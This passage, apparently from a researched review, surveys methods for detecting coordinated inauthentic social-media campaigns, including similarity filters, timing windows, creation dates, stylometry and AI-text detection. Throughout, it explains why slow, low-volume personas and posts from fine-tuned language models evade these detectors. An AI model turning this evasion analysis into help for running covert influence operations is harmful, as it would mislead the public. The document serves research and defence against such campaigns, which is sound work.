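| Cuba | 503 | 428 (85%) | 0.97 |
| Ecuador | 786 | 227 (29%) | 0.93 |
| UAE | 3,658 | 2,822 (77%) | 0.88 |
| Iran 3 | 210 | 173 (82%) | 0.76 |
| China 1 | 699 | 124 (18%) | 0.67 |
| Iran 4 | 2,519 | 227 (9%) | 0.63 |
| Iran 1 | 660 | 313 (47%) | 0.60 |
| Iran 6 | 209 | 148 (71%) | 0.34 |
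| All nine | 9,822 | 4,937 (50%) | 0.75 (mean) |

An AUC of 0.34 for Iran 6 is worse than guessing, because the genuine accounts mostly ranked as more suspicious than the campaign's. Six of the eight variants scored below 0.5 on this operation. This may be because the control accounts included groups of committed activists who shared more with each other than the operators did. An investigator who didn't already know which accounts belonged to the campaign could not have told that the ranking was reversed.

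The filtered data also make detection look easier than it would be on a platform. Campaign accounts were about 6% of the accounts in the nine datasets, but about half of those left after filtering. On a platform they would usually be well under 1%, so precision would be much lower.

### What the filters remove

Silva and colleagues kept an account only if it had at least ten posts with a hashtag, ten with a link, or ten reposts. They then dropped any item that fewer than ten accounts had used, and kept only accounts that still had ten different items of one kind. These rules removed half of the labelled accounts. More than half of those that remained came from the UAE operation, and without it only 34% would have remained.

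The filters set a minimum because a network would otherwise be full of perfect matches between people who had barely posted. For example, two accounts that have each used a single hashtag once have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 if the hashtag is the same.

But slow campaigns are much harder to detect this way. A persona that posts once a week and includes a fairly popular hashtag in every fourth post needs 40 weeks to reach ten hashtags, even if it never repeats one. A persona that only writes original remarks, with no links, hashtags or reposts, never qualifies, however long it runs.

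Posting a lot isn't enough either. The China 1 accounts averaged about 2,700 posts each, yet 82% of them failed. A few prolific accounts may have pulled up that average, and many of the rest may have shared things that few others in the data shared.

The rule about items is a particular problem for small campaigns. If eight personas all link to the same obscure website and nobody else does, the filter deletes the link before any comparison. TF-IDF would have given that link one of the highest weights in the data. An investigator who suspects a small campaign would have to relax the rule and check many more coincidences by hand.

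The nine operations also leave out some of the quietest in the collection. By Seckin and colleagues' counts, accounts in the Cuban operation averaged about 9,500 posts each, against 47 in a Thai operation and 24 in an Iranian one from 2020. Neither the Thai nor the Iranian operation had the required 50 campaign accounts and 50 control accounts after filtering. That requirement excluded some busy operations too, but the test still can't show how the method performs on accounts that post a few dozen times.

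### Adding profile traits

Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024) take a different approach in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*. They start with all the posts on one topic, such as Hong Kong, over a few weeks or months, and look for accounts that share both suspicious profile traits and an unusual interest in certain stories. The method needs neither a long history for each account nor labelled examples.

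One method gives an account a flag for each of five traits: no profile description, fewer than 100 posts, text that other accounts have duplicated, use of an unusual app to post, and an average of more than 100 posts a day. Each flag is weak evidence; many genuine people, for example, never fill in their profiles.

The researchers use hashtags to represent narratives, the claims or stories that a campaign promotes. A topic has thousands of hashtags, so they select the 40 whose users have flags at the most abnormal rates, adjusting for the amount of evidence. Flags on 100 of a hashtag's 200 users are much stronger evidence than a flag on one user out of two.

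A statistical model then sorts the accounts into four groups. The researchers set it up to expect one very large group with average rates of flags and hashtags, which represents the genuine public, and three small groups whose rates may be very different. For each account, it uses Bayes' theorem to estimate the probability of belonging to each group:

P(group | flags and hashtags) ∝ P(flags and hashtags | group) × P(group)

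The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The model estimates each group's size and the rates within it from the data, so nobody has to decide in advance which flags matter.

A simplified example using one of the Chinese operations in their data shows how weak signs combine. About 0.3% of the accounts posting about Xinjiang belonged to campaigns. Among the operation's accounts, 98% had no profile description and 93% used #xinjiang, against 21% and 12% of the other accounts. If the traits are independent, the operation's accounts are (98 ÷ 21) × (93 ÷ 12), or about 36 times, as likely as other accounts to have both. Finding both traits therefore raises the probability that an account belongs to the campaign from 0.3% to roughly one in ten. A third sign ten times as common in the campaign would raise it to about one in two.

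Smith and colleagues tested the full model on four Twitter topics, mixing accounts from known operations with many more ordinary ones. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is nearly the same as average precision. Random guessing would score about the base rate.

| Topic | Accounts from known operations | Other accounts | Guessing | Flags only | Hashtags only | Both | Trained on the answers |
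|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang, 2021 | about 1,300 | 450,000 | 0.0030 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Hong Kong, 2020 | 2,100 | 970,000 | 0.0021 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| US election debates, 2020 | 59 | 110,000 | 0.00053 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Black Lives Matter, 2016 | 121 | 69,800 | 0.0017 | 0.0055 | 0.083 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

The combined model scored 76 to 580 times as high as guessing, and 1.3 to 4.8 times as high as the better of the two single sources. In the version published in 2025, the researchers add that it also did much better than two existing unsupervised methods. These base rates are far more realistic than those in the test of the null model. But even a large improvement over guessing can be a modest result. On Black Lives Matter, the score was 76 times as high as guessing but still only 0.13, so most of the accounts on a list long enough to include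 much of the campaign would be genuine.

Individual runs of the model also gave quite different answers, so the researchers averaged 20 runs for each topic, or 40 for Black Lives Matter. In one run, the model found all 89 accounts of the smaller Chinese operation on Xinjiang with no false positives, but the researchers chose that run because they already knew which accounts belonged to the operation.

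The Xinjiang accounts each posted only about nine times on the topic in just over three months, so the method can work with sparse posting, which is its main advantage over the standard approach. However, it had more than a thousand accounts to learn from, and many of them had empty profiles, few posts and duplicated text. A patient operator's personas would have completed profiles and individually worded posts, and none would post 100 times a day. For almost two years, a persona that posts once a week would still trigger the flag for having posted fewer than 100 times, but so would many quiet genuine users. Smith and colleagues designed the method so that analysts can substitute better flags.

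### Video platforms

On TikTok, link sharing and reposts are less visible than they were on Twitter, and much of what users say is in the video. Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, tried the standard method on roughly 793,000 videos about the US election that 238,000 users posted in August and September 2024. They couldn't examine reposts because few were visible in the data.

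The researchers could still connect accounts through the hashtags and links they shared. One cluster contained 68 accounts that used identical sequences of hashtags and had usernames beginning with a candidate's name. Another had 16 accounts in August and 33 in September, all promoting the same film website. The researchers also found clusters by looking for accounts that posted at almost the same time.

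Comparing what people said in the videos was much less useful. Many users posted the same clips from rallies and news broadcasts, so the network of similar transcripts remained too dense to reveal any group. Comments on the same video also tended to resemble each other. Users who made video replies to the same people, or combined their own videos with the same person's, were mostly having ordinary political arguments.

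The researchers had no ground truth, so they judged the clusters by inspecting usernames, profiles and videos, and they can't say how many campaigns they missed. Accounts in several of the clusters had reused whole videos or posted within minutes of each other, which a slow campaign wouldn't need to do.

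## Can accounts be linked by when they act?

Shared timing is strong evidence of a fast campaign because independent people rarely do the same thing in the same minute. If two people each share an article at a random time on the same day, the chance that they do so within a minute of each other is about 1 in 700. One coincidence means little, but several between the same two accounts are hard to explain by luck. Fast campaigns produce many such coincidences because one person or program often operates all the accounts in one session. The TikTok accounts that Luceri and colleagues found promoting a film website posted within five minutes of each other. The accounts used no hashtags, so comparing hashtags would have missed them.

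Genuine people also act at the same time when a goal in a match, a television debate or a breaking story prompts them. Researchers therefore look for repeated coincidences, and must choose a time window, which is the longest gap between two acts that still counts as a coincidence.

### Windows and decay

Suppose one account reposts a message at 10:58 and another reposts it at 11:03. The simplest approach is to divide the day into adjacent windows, such as one for each hour. This would miss the pair because the reposts fall into different windows, although they are only five minutes apart. Sliding windows overlap, so hour-long windows starting every 30 minutes would catch both reposts between 10:30 and 11:30, but there are twice as many windows to process. Action-centred windows open whenever an account acts, so a ten-minute window opening at 10:58 would include both reposts. Researchers have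 mostly used action-centred windows for gaps of seconds or a few minutes.

Any fixed window has a sharp edge. With a limit of one hour, a gap of 59 minutes counts as much as a gap of one second, and a gap of 61 minutes counts for nothing. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, replace the edge with a weight that shrinks as the gap grows. Each time one account uses an item, such as a link, they measure how long it takes the other account to use it next. Each gap then adds this amount to the connection between the two accounts:

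*e*^(−*β* × gap) ÷ (*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of accounts that used the item, so popular items count for less, and *β* sets how quickly the weight decays. If one account shares a link at 9:00 and 9:05 and another shares it at 9:07, the gaps are seven and two minutes. With *β* at 0.1 per minute and three accounts sharing the link, the connection is (0.50 + 0.82) ÷ 2 = 0.66. If 1,001 accounts had shared the link, the connection would be 0.0013.

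The researchers built separate networks for hashtags, reposts, mentions and links. For each network, they tried values of *β* from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one that divided the network most clearly into groups. If the gaps are in minutes, as in the paper's own illustration, the smallest value above zero halves the weight every 69 minutes, so two personas that share the same link three days apart would add practically nothing to their connection. At zero, the method ignores time and only counts shared items. Detecting a slow campaign would therefore require either that setting or much smaller steps.

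Iannucci and colleagues compared 20 methods on the 26 labelled Twitter operations that Seckin and colleagues had collected. On a measure that rewards large groups made up mostly of campaign accounts, combining all four decay-weighted networks gave the best average rank, 3.1. A method that looked only at mentions, with fixed five-minute windows, averaged 3.4 on that measure and came first on the average of all six measures. Decay weighting is therefore not clearly more accurate than a well-chosen fixed window, but investigators who use it don't have to guess the right window, or the right kind of act, before they know what the campaign looks like.

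The researchers also simulated six coordinated accounts that acted only 15 to 20 times in total during a week, among 40 ordinary accounts that acted 1,000 times. The method separated the two groups perfectly in all but one test. But the coordinated accounts acted in bursts of about one action a minute, and no simulation spread their actions over days.

### Which windows expose which campaigns

Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi carried out the first systematic test of window length in *Setting the clock* (2026). They applied one method to 14 labelled operations with windows of 10 seconds, one minute, 15 minutes, one hour, six hours, 12 hours and one day. In each window they linked accounts that had reposted the same post, then merged each pair of neighbouring windows and used a standard algorithm to divide the network into groups. They used the labels only afterwards, to check which groups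 consisted mostly of campaign accounts.

The shortest windows often gave very high precision, but Panayiotou and colleagues calculated precision only for windows in which at least one group was mostly campaign accounts. In the Egypt–UAE and Ghana–Nigeria operations, more than 80% of windows had such a group, even short ones. In the Armenia and Venezuela 1 operations, short windows almost never did, and most other operations fell in between.

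Longer time windows detected slower coordination, but precision generally fell as the windows began to include genuine users who had reposted the same things hours apart. Longer windows also gave investigators more groups to check.

| Operation | Short windows with a mostly-campaign group | Average groups, 10-second windows | Average groups, 1-hour windows | Average groups, 1-day windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
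| Egypt–UAE | More than 80% | 1.5 | 3.8 | 14 |
| Ghana–Nigeria | More than 80% | 1.3 | 9.5 | 83 |
| Armenia | Almost none | 1.4 | 8.3 | 77 |
| Venezuela 1 | Almost none | 2.5 | 34 | 196 |

An investigator without labels wouldn't know which of the 196 groups to examine first. How often a group's members repost the same posts is an unreliable guide. In the Egypt–UAE operation, almost all the accounts in the largest group in the one-minute windows belonged to the campaign, yet they rarely had more than one repost in common within a window. Panayiotou and colleagues conclude that precision and repetition measure different things, and that a group whose members often repost the same posts may include many genuine people.

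Panayiotou and colleagues found that precision and recall barely changed when they used windows that overlapped by 50% or 80% instead of adjacent windows. They acknowledge that merging neighbouring windows may have already provided most of the benefit of overlap. They tested only reposts and only one grouping algorithm.

Silva and colleagues had ranked Venezuela 1's accounts almost perfectly by comparing what they shared and ignoring when they shared it. The two tests used different measures and filters, but together they suggest that a campaign can be nearly undetectable in short time windows and still be easy to find through the items its accounts have in common.

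The best sign that timing can help detect accounts that post little comes from the Thai operation, whose accounts averaged 47 posts each. Using decay-weighted reposts, Iannucci and colleagues found a group with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.53, but they used the labels to pick the best group. A search for reposts within 60 seconds found almost none of the campaign. The Thai data in the test by Panayiotou and colleagues covered too short a period for one-day windows, so the campaign may have been low-volume without being slow.

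Neither test sorted accounts by how often they posted. Panayiotou and colleagues tried no time window longer than a day, so personas that repost the same item three days apart would usually fall outside their windows.

### Groups that stay together

Investigators can also check whether the same accounts repeatedly appear together, even if they never act at the same moment. Few researchers have studied how coordination changes over time, and Mannocci and colleagues attribute this to the long monitoring such studies require.

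In *Temporal Dynamics of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2023), Tardelli, Nizzoli and colleagues studied the last month before the 2019 British election and the 2020 US election. They linked accounts that had reposted the same posts within a seven-day window, moving the window forward one day at a time. They then used an algorithm to follow the groups of linked accounts from one window to the next.

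They tested the method on a month of data from an operation by the government of Honduras, using the F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. The F1 score ranged from 0.75 to 0.91 depending on the window settings, and was highest with three-day windows that moved two days at a time. A single network covering the whole month scored 0.82, better than some of the windowed versions. The scoring left out groups that contained no campaign accounts, which an investigator without labels would also have had to examine.

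Staying in the same group isn't evidence of deception. In the British data, about half of the accounts did so for the whole month. The share was 68% to 79% among supporters of Scottish independence, advocates of tactical voting and campaigners against changes to women's pensions. In most of the American groups it was about 18%. Tardelli and colleagues didn't try to judge which groups in the election data were inauthentic.

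Repeated activity can still help link accounts once investigators have another reason to suspect a group. Many of the TikTok accounts that promoted the film website in August 2024 did so again in September, which made it less likely that they resembled each other by chance.

The method can link an account to a group only if it reposts the same things as other members within the same few days, and does so over several weeks. Tardelli and colleagues didn't test it on quiet accounts. In the election data they kept only the top 1% of users by number of reposts, who had made about 44% of all reposts. A persona that reposted once a week would have been far below that cut-off.

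### How an account changes

Another approach examines how each account's behavior changes over time. Operators often change what an account does, for instance when they start using it for a new campaign. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) measured these changes and found that accounts in the same campaign tend to change in similar ways.

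They turned each account's activity into a string of symbols, such as T for a post, r for a repost and p for a reply. A second string recorded whether each post contained text, links, hashtags or images. Their best version for influence operations started a new session after a pause of more than an hour and measured the distance between each session and the next.

A simplified calculation counts the symbols in each session and uses one minus the cosine similarity of the counts as the distance between sessions. If an account makes two posts and one repost in one session and one post and two reposts in the next, the distance is 0.2. If the next session has only four reposts, the distance is 0.55. The researchers collected all of an account's distances into two histograms, one for actions and one for content, and trained a classifier on them.

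Genuine accounts mostly showed moderate changes, with distances between 0.1 and 0.3. Accounts in the same campaign had similar patterns, but these differed from one campaign to another. Across 32 operations, the behaviour-change classifier's average F1 score was 0.88, against 0.76 for a method that compared when accounts were active, 0.56 for shared hashtags and 0.53 for shared reposts. It did worse than the other methods on Spain, scoring 0.81 against 0.98 for shared reposts.

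The researchers also tested a network of 1,140 accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts promoting cryptocurrency scams. Behaviour change scored 0.94, but shared reposts and activity timing each scored 0.99. AI-written text doesn't hide accounts that repost each other and keep the same unusual schedule.

The comparison of methods favours behaviour change because its classifier learned from labelled accounts in the same campaign. The classifier can help investigators find more members of a network they have partly exposed, but it couldn't have supplied the first lead. The test also used equal numbers of campaign and genuine accounts. A precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.88 imply that the classifier flagged about one in nine genuine accounts. If one account in 200 belonged to the campaign and the error rates stayed the same, only about 4% of the flagged accounts would belong to the campaign.

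Each account needed at least three sessions. A persona that posts once a week would have three after two weeks, but each session would contain a single post. In the simplified calculation, the distance between two such sessions is 0 if both are the same kind of act and 1 otherwise, and a quiet genuine user would produce the same values. Ariyarathne and colleagues tried dividing histories by week but didn't use that version on the influence operations, because most genuine accounts hadn't posted consistently enough. They also skipped periods when the campaign was inactive.

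Their test included the Thai accounts, on which the classifier scored 0.94, so it can work despite low totals. They didn't report results for accounts that posted only a few times a month.

### Creation dates

An account's creation date is one of the few signals available for a persona that has hardly posted. It can also link accounts that never act on the same day. *Characterizing Retweet Bots* (2021) examined accounts sold to boost other people's posts. In one of its datasets, 3,750 accounts, or 70% of the total, had been opened within four days in October 2013. The second dataset had no such cluster, probably because the sellers had taken over ordinary people's accounts.

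*Investigating coordinated account creation using burst detection and network analysis* (2023) examined creation dates on a much larger scale, using 541 million tweets about the 2020 US elections by 21 million users. The researchers counted how many of these users had joined on each day over ten years, then compared each day with the 54 days around it, leaving out the three days immediately before and after. At the middle of three sensitivity settings, 112 days had unusually high counts.

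Accounts opened on those days communicated with more similar sets of people, agreed more about postal voting and masks, and were more likely to share links to unreliable sites than accounts opened on other days. The share of likely bots was only 1.6 percentage points higher. At the strictest setting, ten of the 51 bursts came in the days after US elections, when many real people joined. The researchers say platforms shouldn't use the signal by itself.

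Small campaigns would also go unnoticed in data of this size. An average of at most about 5,800 accounts were created per day, so twenty personas opened together would add well under 1% to the day's count. Creation dates are much more useful once other evidence has narrowed the search to a few dozen accounts. The study didn't separate quiet accounts from busy ones.

### Dormancy and silence

An old creation date followed by a long silence is more distinctive than the date alone. Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025) investigated a network on X that promoted regime change in Iran. The first 37 accounts, supplied by Darren Linvill and his team at Clemson University, were all created in 2023, and almost all stayed silent until January 2025. They also posted during the same hours, used X's less common web app, had stolen profile pictures and shared identical strings of hashtags.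 Many genuine users leave a new account unused for a year, but few groups of strangers would match on all of these points.

Resuming posts after a long gap is weak evidence of coordination by itself. *Investigating Coordinated 'Social' Targeting of High-Profile Twitter Accounts* (2020) found many very old Twitter accounts that had recently resumed posting after gaps of a year or more, but couldn't establish why. Sellers sometimes hold accounts for up to a year before selling them, but people also return to a platform for their own reasons.

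To use dormancy, investigators need each account's creation date and the dates of its posts on either side of the gap. An account that posts very rarely may show no clear gap. The accounts in the Citizen Lab case had become active enough to share content and hashtags, so the case doesn't show whether dormancy works for accounts that post a few times a month.

Accounts can also go silent together. UK Defence Journal reported in January 2026 that X accounts posing as supporters of Scottish independence stopped posting almost simultaneously when Iran cut itself off from the internet, as they had during a shutdown in June 2025. The New Arab's *UK says pro-indy Scotland X accounts went silent as Iran cut net* (2026) reports that British authorities were examining the networks, and notes that the independence movement is a popular grassroots movement with no connection to the Iranian government.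 Linvill and Warren's *What's Hiding Under the Kilt?* (2024) had already attributed to Iran a network of more than 80 X accounts promoting Scottish independence.

The silence stood out because such accounts post often. According to The Jerusalem Post, a later Clemson study found that 61 linked accounts had published 59,403 original posts, an average of nearly 1,000 each. A persona that posts once a week at random times would have about a 49% chance of posting nothing during a five-day shutdown, so its silence would be almost no evidence of a link.

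Personas that rarely post could still provide strong evidence of coordination if they all went silent together. If twenty independent people each averaged one post a week at random times, the chance that all twenty would be silent for the same five days is less than one in a million. But investigators would need to have identified the twenty accounts some other way, because roughly half of the millions of users who post that rarely would also have been silent on those days.

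When an account has little history, a detector can also use evidence from the accounts connected to it. *Detecting Inactive Cyberwarriors from Online Forums* (2023), a study of paid commenters on discussion forums, tested detection on accounts with little activity. Combining each account's limited record with information about the accounts connected to it improved detection of both quiet and busy spammers. This method would have less useful evidence about a persona that interacts mostly with genuine people.

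## Can accounts be linked by how they write when an AI writes for them?

Investigators can still analyze the text of accounts that share no links and keep no schedule. They can ask whether one person wrote a set of posts, whether a machine wrote them, and whether they promote the same message. The answer to one question doesn't determine the others. Unconnected people can promote the same message in their own words, and one operator can use a language model to run personas that argue with each other, as IntelEye's accounts did over Netanyahu. Each question needs a different method, and each method can also link innocent people.

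| Question | Method | Innocent reason for a match |
|---|---|---|
| Did one person write these posts? | Authorship analysis | Two people use the same language model |
| Did a machine write them? | Machine-text detection | A genuine user drafts posts with AI |
| Do they push the same message? | Semantic similarity | Supporters of a cause agree with each other |

### Authorship analysis

Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, focuses on habits that writers rarely notice. People differ in how often they use function words such as "the", "upon" and "by", which appear in texts on any topic. Short character sequences capture spelling, punctuation and word endings. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) describes the classic example, in which Mosteller and Wallace counted 70 function words to decide whether James Madison or Alexander Hamilton had written twelve disputed Federalist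 Papers. Their task was attribution, which means picking an author from a small pool. Linking two personas is closer to verification, which means testing whether a particular person wrote a text.

Habitual errors and quirks can also give a writer away. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and sent emails in her name for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but forensic linguists noticed that he used them in a different grammatical role.

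Authorship analysis needs a lot of text, and a persona that posts 25 words a week produces only 1,300 words a year. According to the survey *Authorship identification under domain shift*, one study found that reliable attribution needed about 5,000 words of an English novel, which would take the persona almost four years to write. Shorter texts can still be useful. Verification systems tested on German reached an F1 score of about 0.78 with 25 words and nearly 1.0 with 900. Accuracy also falls as the number of candidates grows. On one collection, a method based on three-character sequences picked the right author about 80% of the time from two candidates and about 11% from 145. Authorship analysis is therefore better for testing a short list of suspects than for searching a platform.

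### When one model words every persona

If a language model writes the posts, their style is largely the model's. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that when language models rewrote personal stories, different people's styles became more alike. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 left more traces of the original writer than Claude or Gemini did. *LLMpedia* (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles as different political personas. The personas changed what an article covered, but the function-word profiles of the same model's personas had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.98. Part of that similarity is not due to the model, because any two English texts use words like "the" and "of" at broadly similar rates.

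A shared style is weak evidence that AI-written accounts are linked, because twenty personas using one model would share their style with everyone else who uses it. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models and found that between 2024 and 2026 each model became more consistent with itself, but the models did not become more like one another. A text's style can therefore point to the company that made the model, but not to which of its many customers used it.

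In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked language models which company's model had written a story, news article or opinion piece. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 20% of texts from eight other developers' models. Opus 5.5 and two other strong models attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. A campaign that ran on Kimi K3 could therefore look like a group of ordinary Claude users.

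Desai and colleagues also asked models to name the human author of a single text, without a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 confidential conference reviews and the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. It was right 69% of the time for users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, and 2% of the time for users who had not posted there in that period. The model apparently recognised people whose writing it had seen in training. An investigator might use this to connect a hand-written persona to an operator who posts heavily under another name, but the model would rarely recognise the persona itself if it had almost no posting history.

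AI writing mostly removes even that possibility. Among public peer reviews that a detector had labelled as AI-generated, the models named the right reviewer only 1–4% of the time. Matches can also be false. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote comments in the style of Reddit users. For 74 of the 166 accounts that it knew and had identified best, it attributed at least one of its own two imitations to the real person.

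Authorship analysis is more reliable when a persona impersonates a real person who has left genuine writing, as some of Secondary Infektion's Facebook accounts did. An invented persona has no such writing to compare. Zeng and Nini had OpenAI's GPT-4o imitate real people's emails, text messages and tweets, then ran established verification methods on the results. The methods generally rejected the imitations, and some did so more accurately than they rejected texts by other people. One reason was that the model's vocabulary was more varied than that of the people it imitated. For tweets, the test used 2,000 tokens (roughly, words) of known writing and 500 of disputed writing. An account posting weekly would take about five months to produce those 500 tokens.

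### Detecting machine-written posts

Some machine-text detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Others measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because generated text tends to be more predictable. Investigators can also prompt a strong language model to classify a text as human- or machine-written.

The best detectors now do very well on long texts. Desai and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-generated documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written ones. The documents in their collection averaged 751 words, as much as the persona with 25-word posts would write in 30 weeks. *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of posts about disasters, reports that the cues that detectors use on essays or news may be weak or even reversed in short posts.

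*When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) tested detection on short posts in conditions closer to an influence operation. The researchers generated 505,159 tweets on eleven contentious topics, such as Brexit and abortion, using both ordinary models and models fine-tuned (trained further) on real tweets. The table shows accuracy on equal numbers of human and machine tweets, so guessing would score 50%.

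| Who or what judged the tweets | Ordinary GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on that same model's tweets | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The 71.6% applies when the defender has examples from the operator's private model, which would be rare. Detectors trained only on text from ordinary models scored 50–56% on tweets from the fine-tuned ones. Training on text from a closely related fine-tuned model worked better, but was still less accurate than training on text from the same model. For one small Llama model, accuracy fell from 86% to 78% when the training examples came from a version that differed only in the number of tweets used to fine-tune it.

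A newer study, *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026), had more encouraging results. The researchers had models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users, using each person's past messages, and trained detectors on the output. On messages of the same kind, the best detector had an AUC of 0.97, ranging from 0.92 for messages under 50 characters to 0.99 for those over 150. On real posts from Twitter bots that were not in the training data, the best AUC was only 0.72 for a single post. Averaging the scores of all of an account's posts raised the AUC to 0.99, and 20 posts per account were enough for about 0.97.

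The Twitter data came from 2023 and from bots that had exposed themselves, so Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that today's bots may be much harder to find. They also didn't test fine-tuned models. Still, the increase from 0.72 to 0.99 matters for slow campaigns, because a persona that posts once a week reaches 20 posts in five months.

### Why one post may never be enough

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on how well any detector can do. It depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between human and machine text. To find it, take the rule that best separates the two, and subtract the share of human posts it flags from the share of machine posts it flags. If the best possible rule flags 30% of machine posts and 10% of human ones, TV is 0.2. The limit is:

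AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV² ÷ 2

With a TV of 0.2, no detector can have an AUC above 0.68 (0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02), and a detector that flags only 1% of human posts can catch at most 21% of machine posts. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV will shrink as better models imitate people more closely. Their estimates for four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fit this pattern, though they reduced the vocabulary to five categories to make the calculation possible.

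The prediction hasn't yet come true for ordinary long texts. One detector catches 97% of machine-written documents and flags almost no human ones, which is possible only if TV is at least 0.97. For tweets from the fine-tuned GPT-4o, the same reasoning shows only that TV is at least 0.43.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the limit in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, but point out that it applies to one sample at a time. An investigator can usually collect many posts from an account, and small differences add up. Suppose machine posts use a certain phrase 30% of the time, human posts use it 20% of the time, and nothing else distinguishes them. TV is then 0.1, and the phrase gives an AUC of 0.55 on one post. Counting it across a year of weekly posts raises the AUC to about 0.88, and 200 posts raise it to about 0.99. In general, the number of posts needed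 is proportional to 1 ÷ TV², so halving TV quadruples the number needed.

This reply seems right, but it depends on conditions that matter for slow campaigns. The posts have to come from the same source, so mixing hand-written posts with machine posts on one account weakens the combined evidence. The posts should also be independent of each other, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that more are needed when they aren't. If an account posts only once, that post can't be pooled with others unless other evidence has already tied the account to a group.

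Pooling posts also doesn't help if a detector does no better than chance on each one. If a detector is right about 71.6% of single posts and its errors are independent and equally common for human and machine posts, a majority vote over 21 posts is right about 98% of the time. If the detector is right about only 50% of single posts, the vote is also right 50% of the time. Dawkins and colleagues' results for detectors that had not seen the operator's model are much closer to the 50% case.

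### Estimating a share instead of judging posts

Researchers can estimate how much of a collection is machine-written without deciding which posts are. Suppose a detector flags 50% of machine posts and 1% of human ones, and it flags 1,980 posts out of 100,000. The machine-written share is then:

(share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (1.98% − 1%) ÷ (50% − 1%) = 2%

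So the collection contains about 2,000 machine-written posts. This estimate is correct even though the detector missed half of them and 980 of the posts it flagged were written by people. But it depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If that rate were actually 1.5%, the estimated share of machine-written posts would fall to 1%.

Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond speculation*, looked for machine-written text in collections of real disinformation. One, MultiClaim, contains social media posts matched to claims reviewed by professional fact-checkers. Two detectors together flagged 0.93% of its posts from 2021 and 1.85% of those from 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. In a sample of posts about the 2024 US election, the flagged share rose from 0.44% in January to 2.39% in November.

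Macko and colleagues conclude that machines wrote or modified at least 1.7% of MultiClaim's 2023 posts. They multiplied the flagged share by 0.93, the lowest precision they had measured for their detectors. But they measured precision on collections where about half the texts were machine-written, and precision falls when machine text is rare. The increase in the flagged share from 2021 to 2023 is better evidence. If all the flags in 2021 were false alarms and the false alarm rate stayed the same, the measured detection rates imply a share of 0.9% to 1.9% in 2023. A separate estimate, based on average detector scores, ranged from 1.5% to 15% depending on the detector.

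Investigators could use a rising share to choose which topic or language to examine, but not which accounts. The rise would also have to be large. Twenty personas posting weekly would add 1,040 posts a year, or about 0.1 percentage points of a collection of a million, and a small change in the false alarm rate would hide that increase.

### Genuine users write with AI too

Machine writing was a much better clue when few people used it. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that 31.1% of the text on the web in August 2026, after filtering for quality, was AI-generated. In their own sample of 1,559 public peer reviews, a detector flagged 770 as AI-generated. Macko and colleagues had already found that detectors flagged similar shares of the real and fake articles in a set of news about US elections, 2.61% and 3.27% respectively.

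Editing an AI draft doesn't necessarily restore a person's own style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people revised AI drafts to match their own style, but the results stayed closer to the model's. Dawkins and colleagues note that many people use AI to write in a language they don't know well, and that detectors may wrongly flag some groups more often than others.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would be a poor way to find campaigns. Suppose five of 10,000 accounts belong to a campaign and all five use AI, as do 10% of the genuine accounts. The detector would flag about 1,005 accounts, of which only 0.5% would belong to the campaign. A machine-written personal story also wouldn't prove that the person in it was invented, since real people ask AI for help with wording.

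### Comparing what posts mean

The remaining approach compares the meanings of posts, regardless of who or what wrote them. A program called a text encoder turns each post into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train the encoder to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two vectors therefore measures how close the posts are in meaning, or their semantic similarity.

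A toy version with three numbers per post shows the idea:

- "The bridge toll will ruin small shops": 0.8, 0.5, 0.1
- "Local businesses can't survive the new crossing charge": 0.7, 0.6, 0.2
- "My shop sells model bridge kits": 0.2, 0.1, 0.9

The two complaints have a similarity of 0.98, although they share almost no words. The advertisement's similarity to the first complaint is only 0.34, but a filter that counted shared words would have linked those two instead, because both contain "bridge" and "shop".

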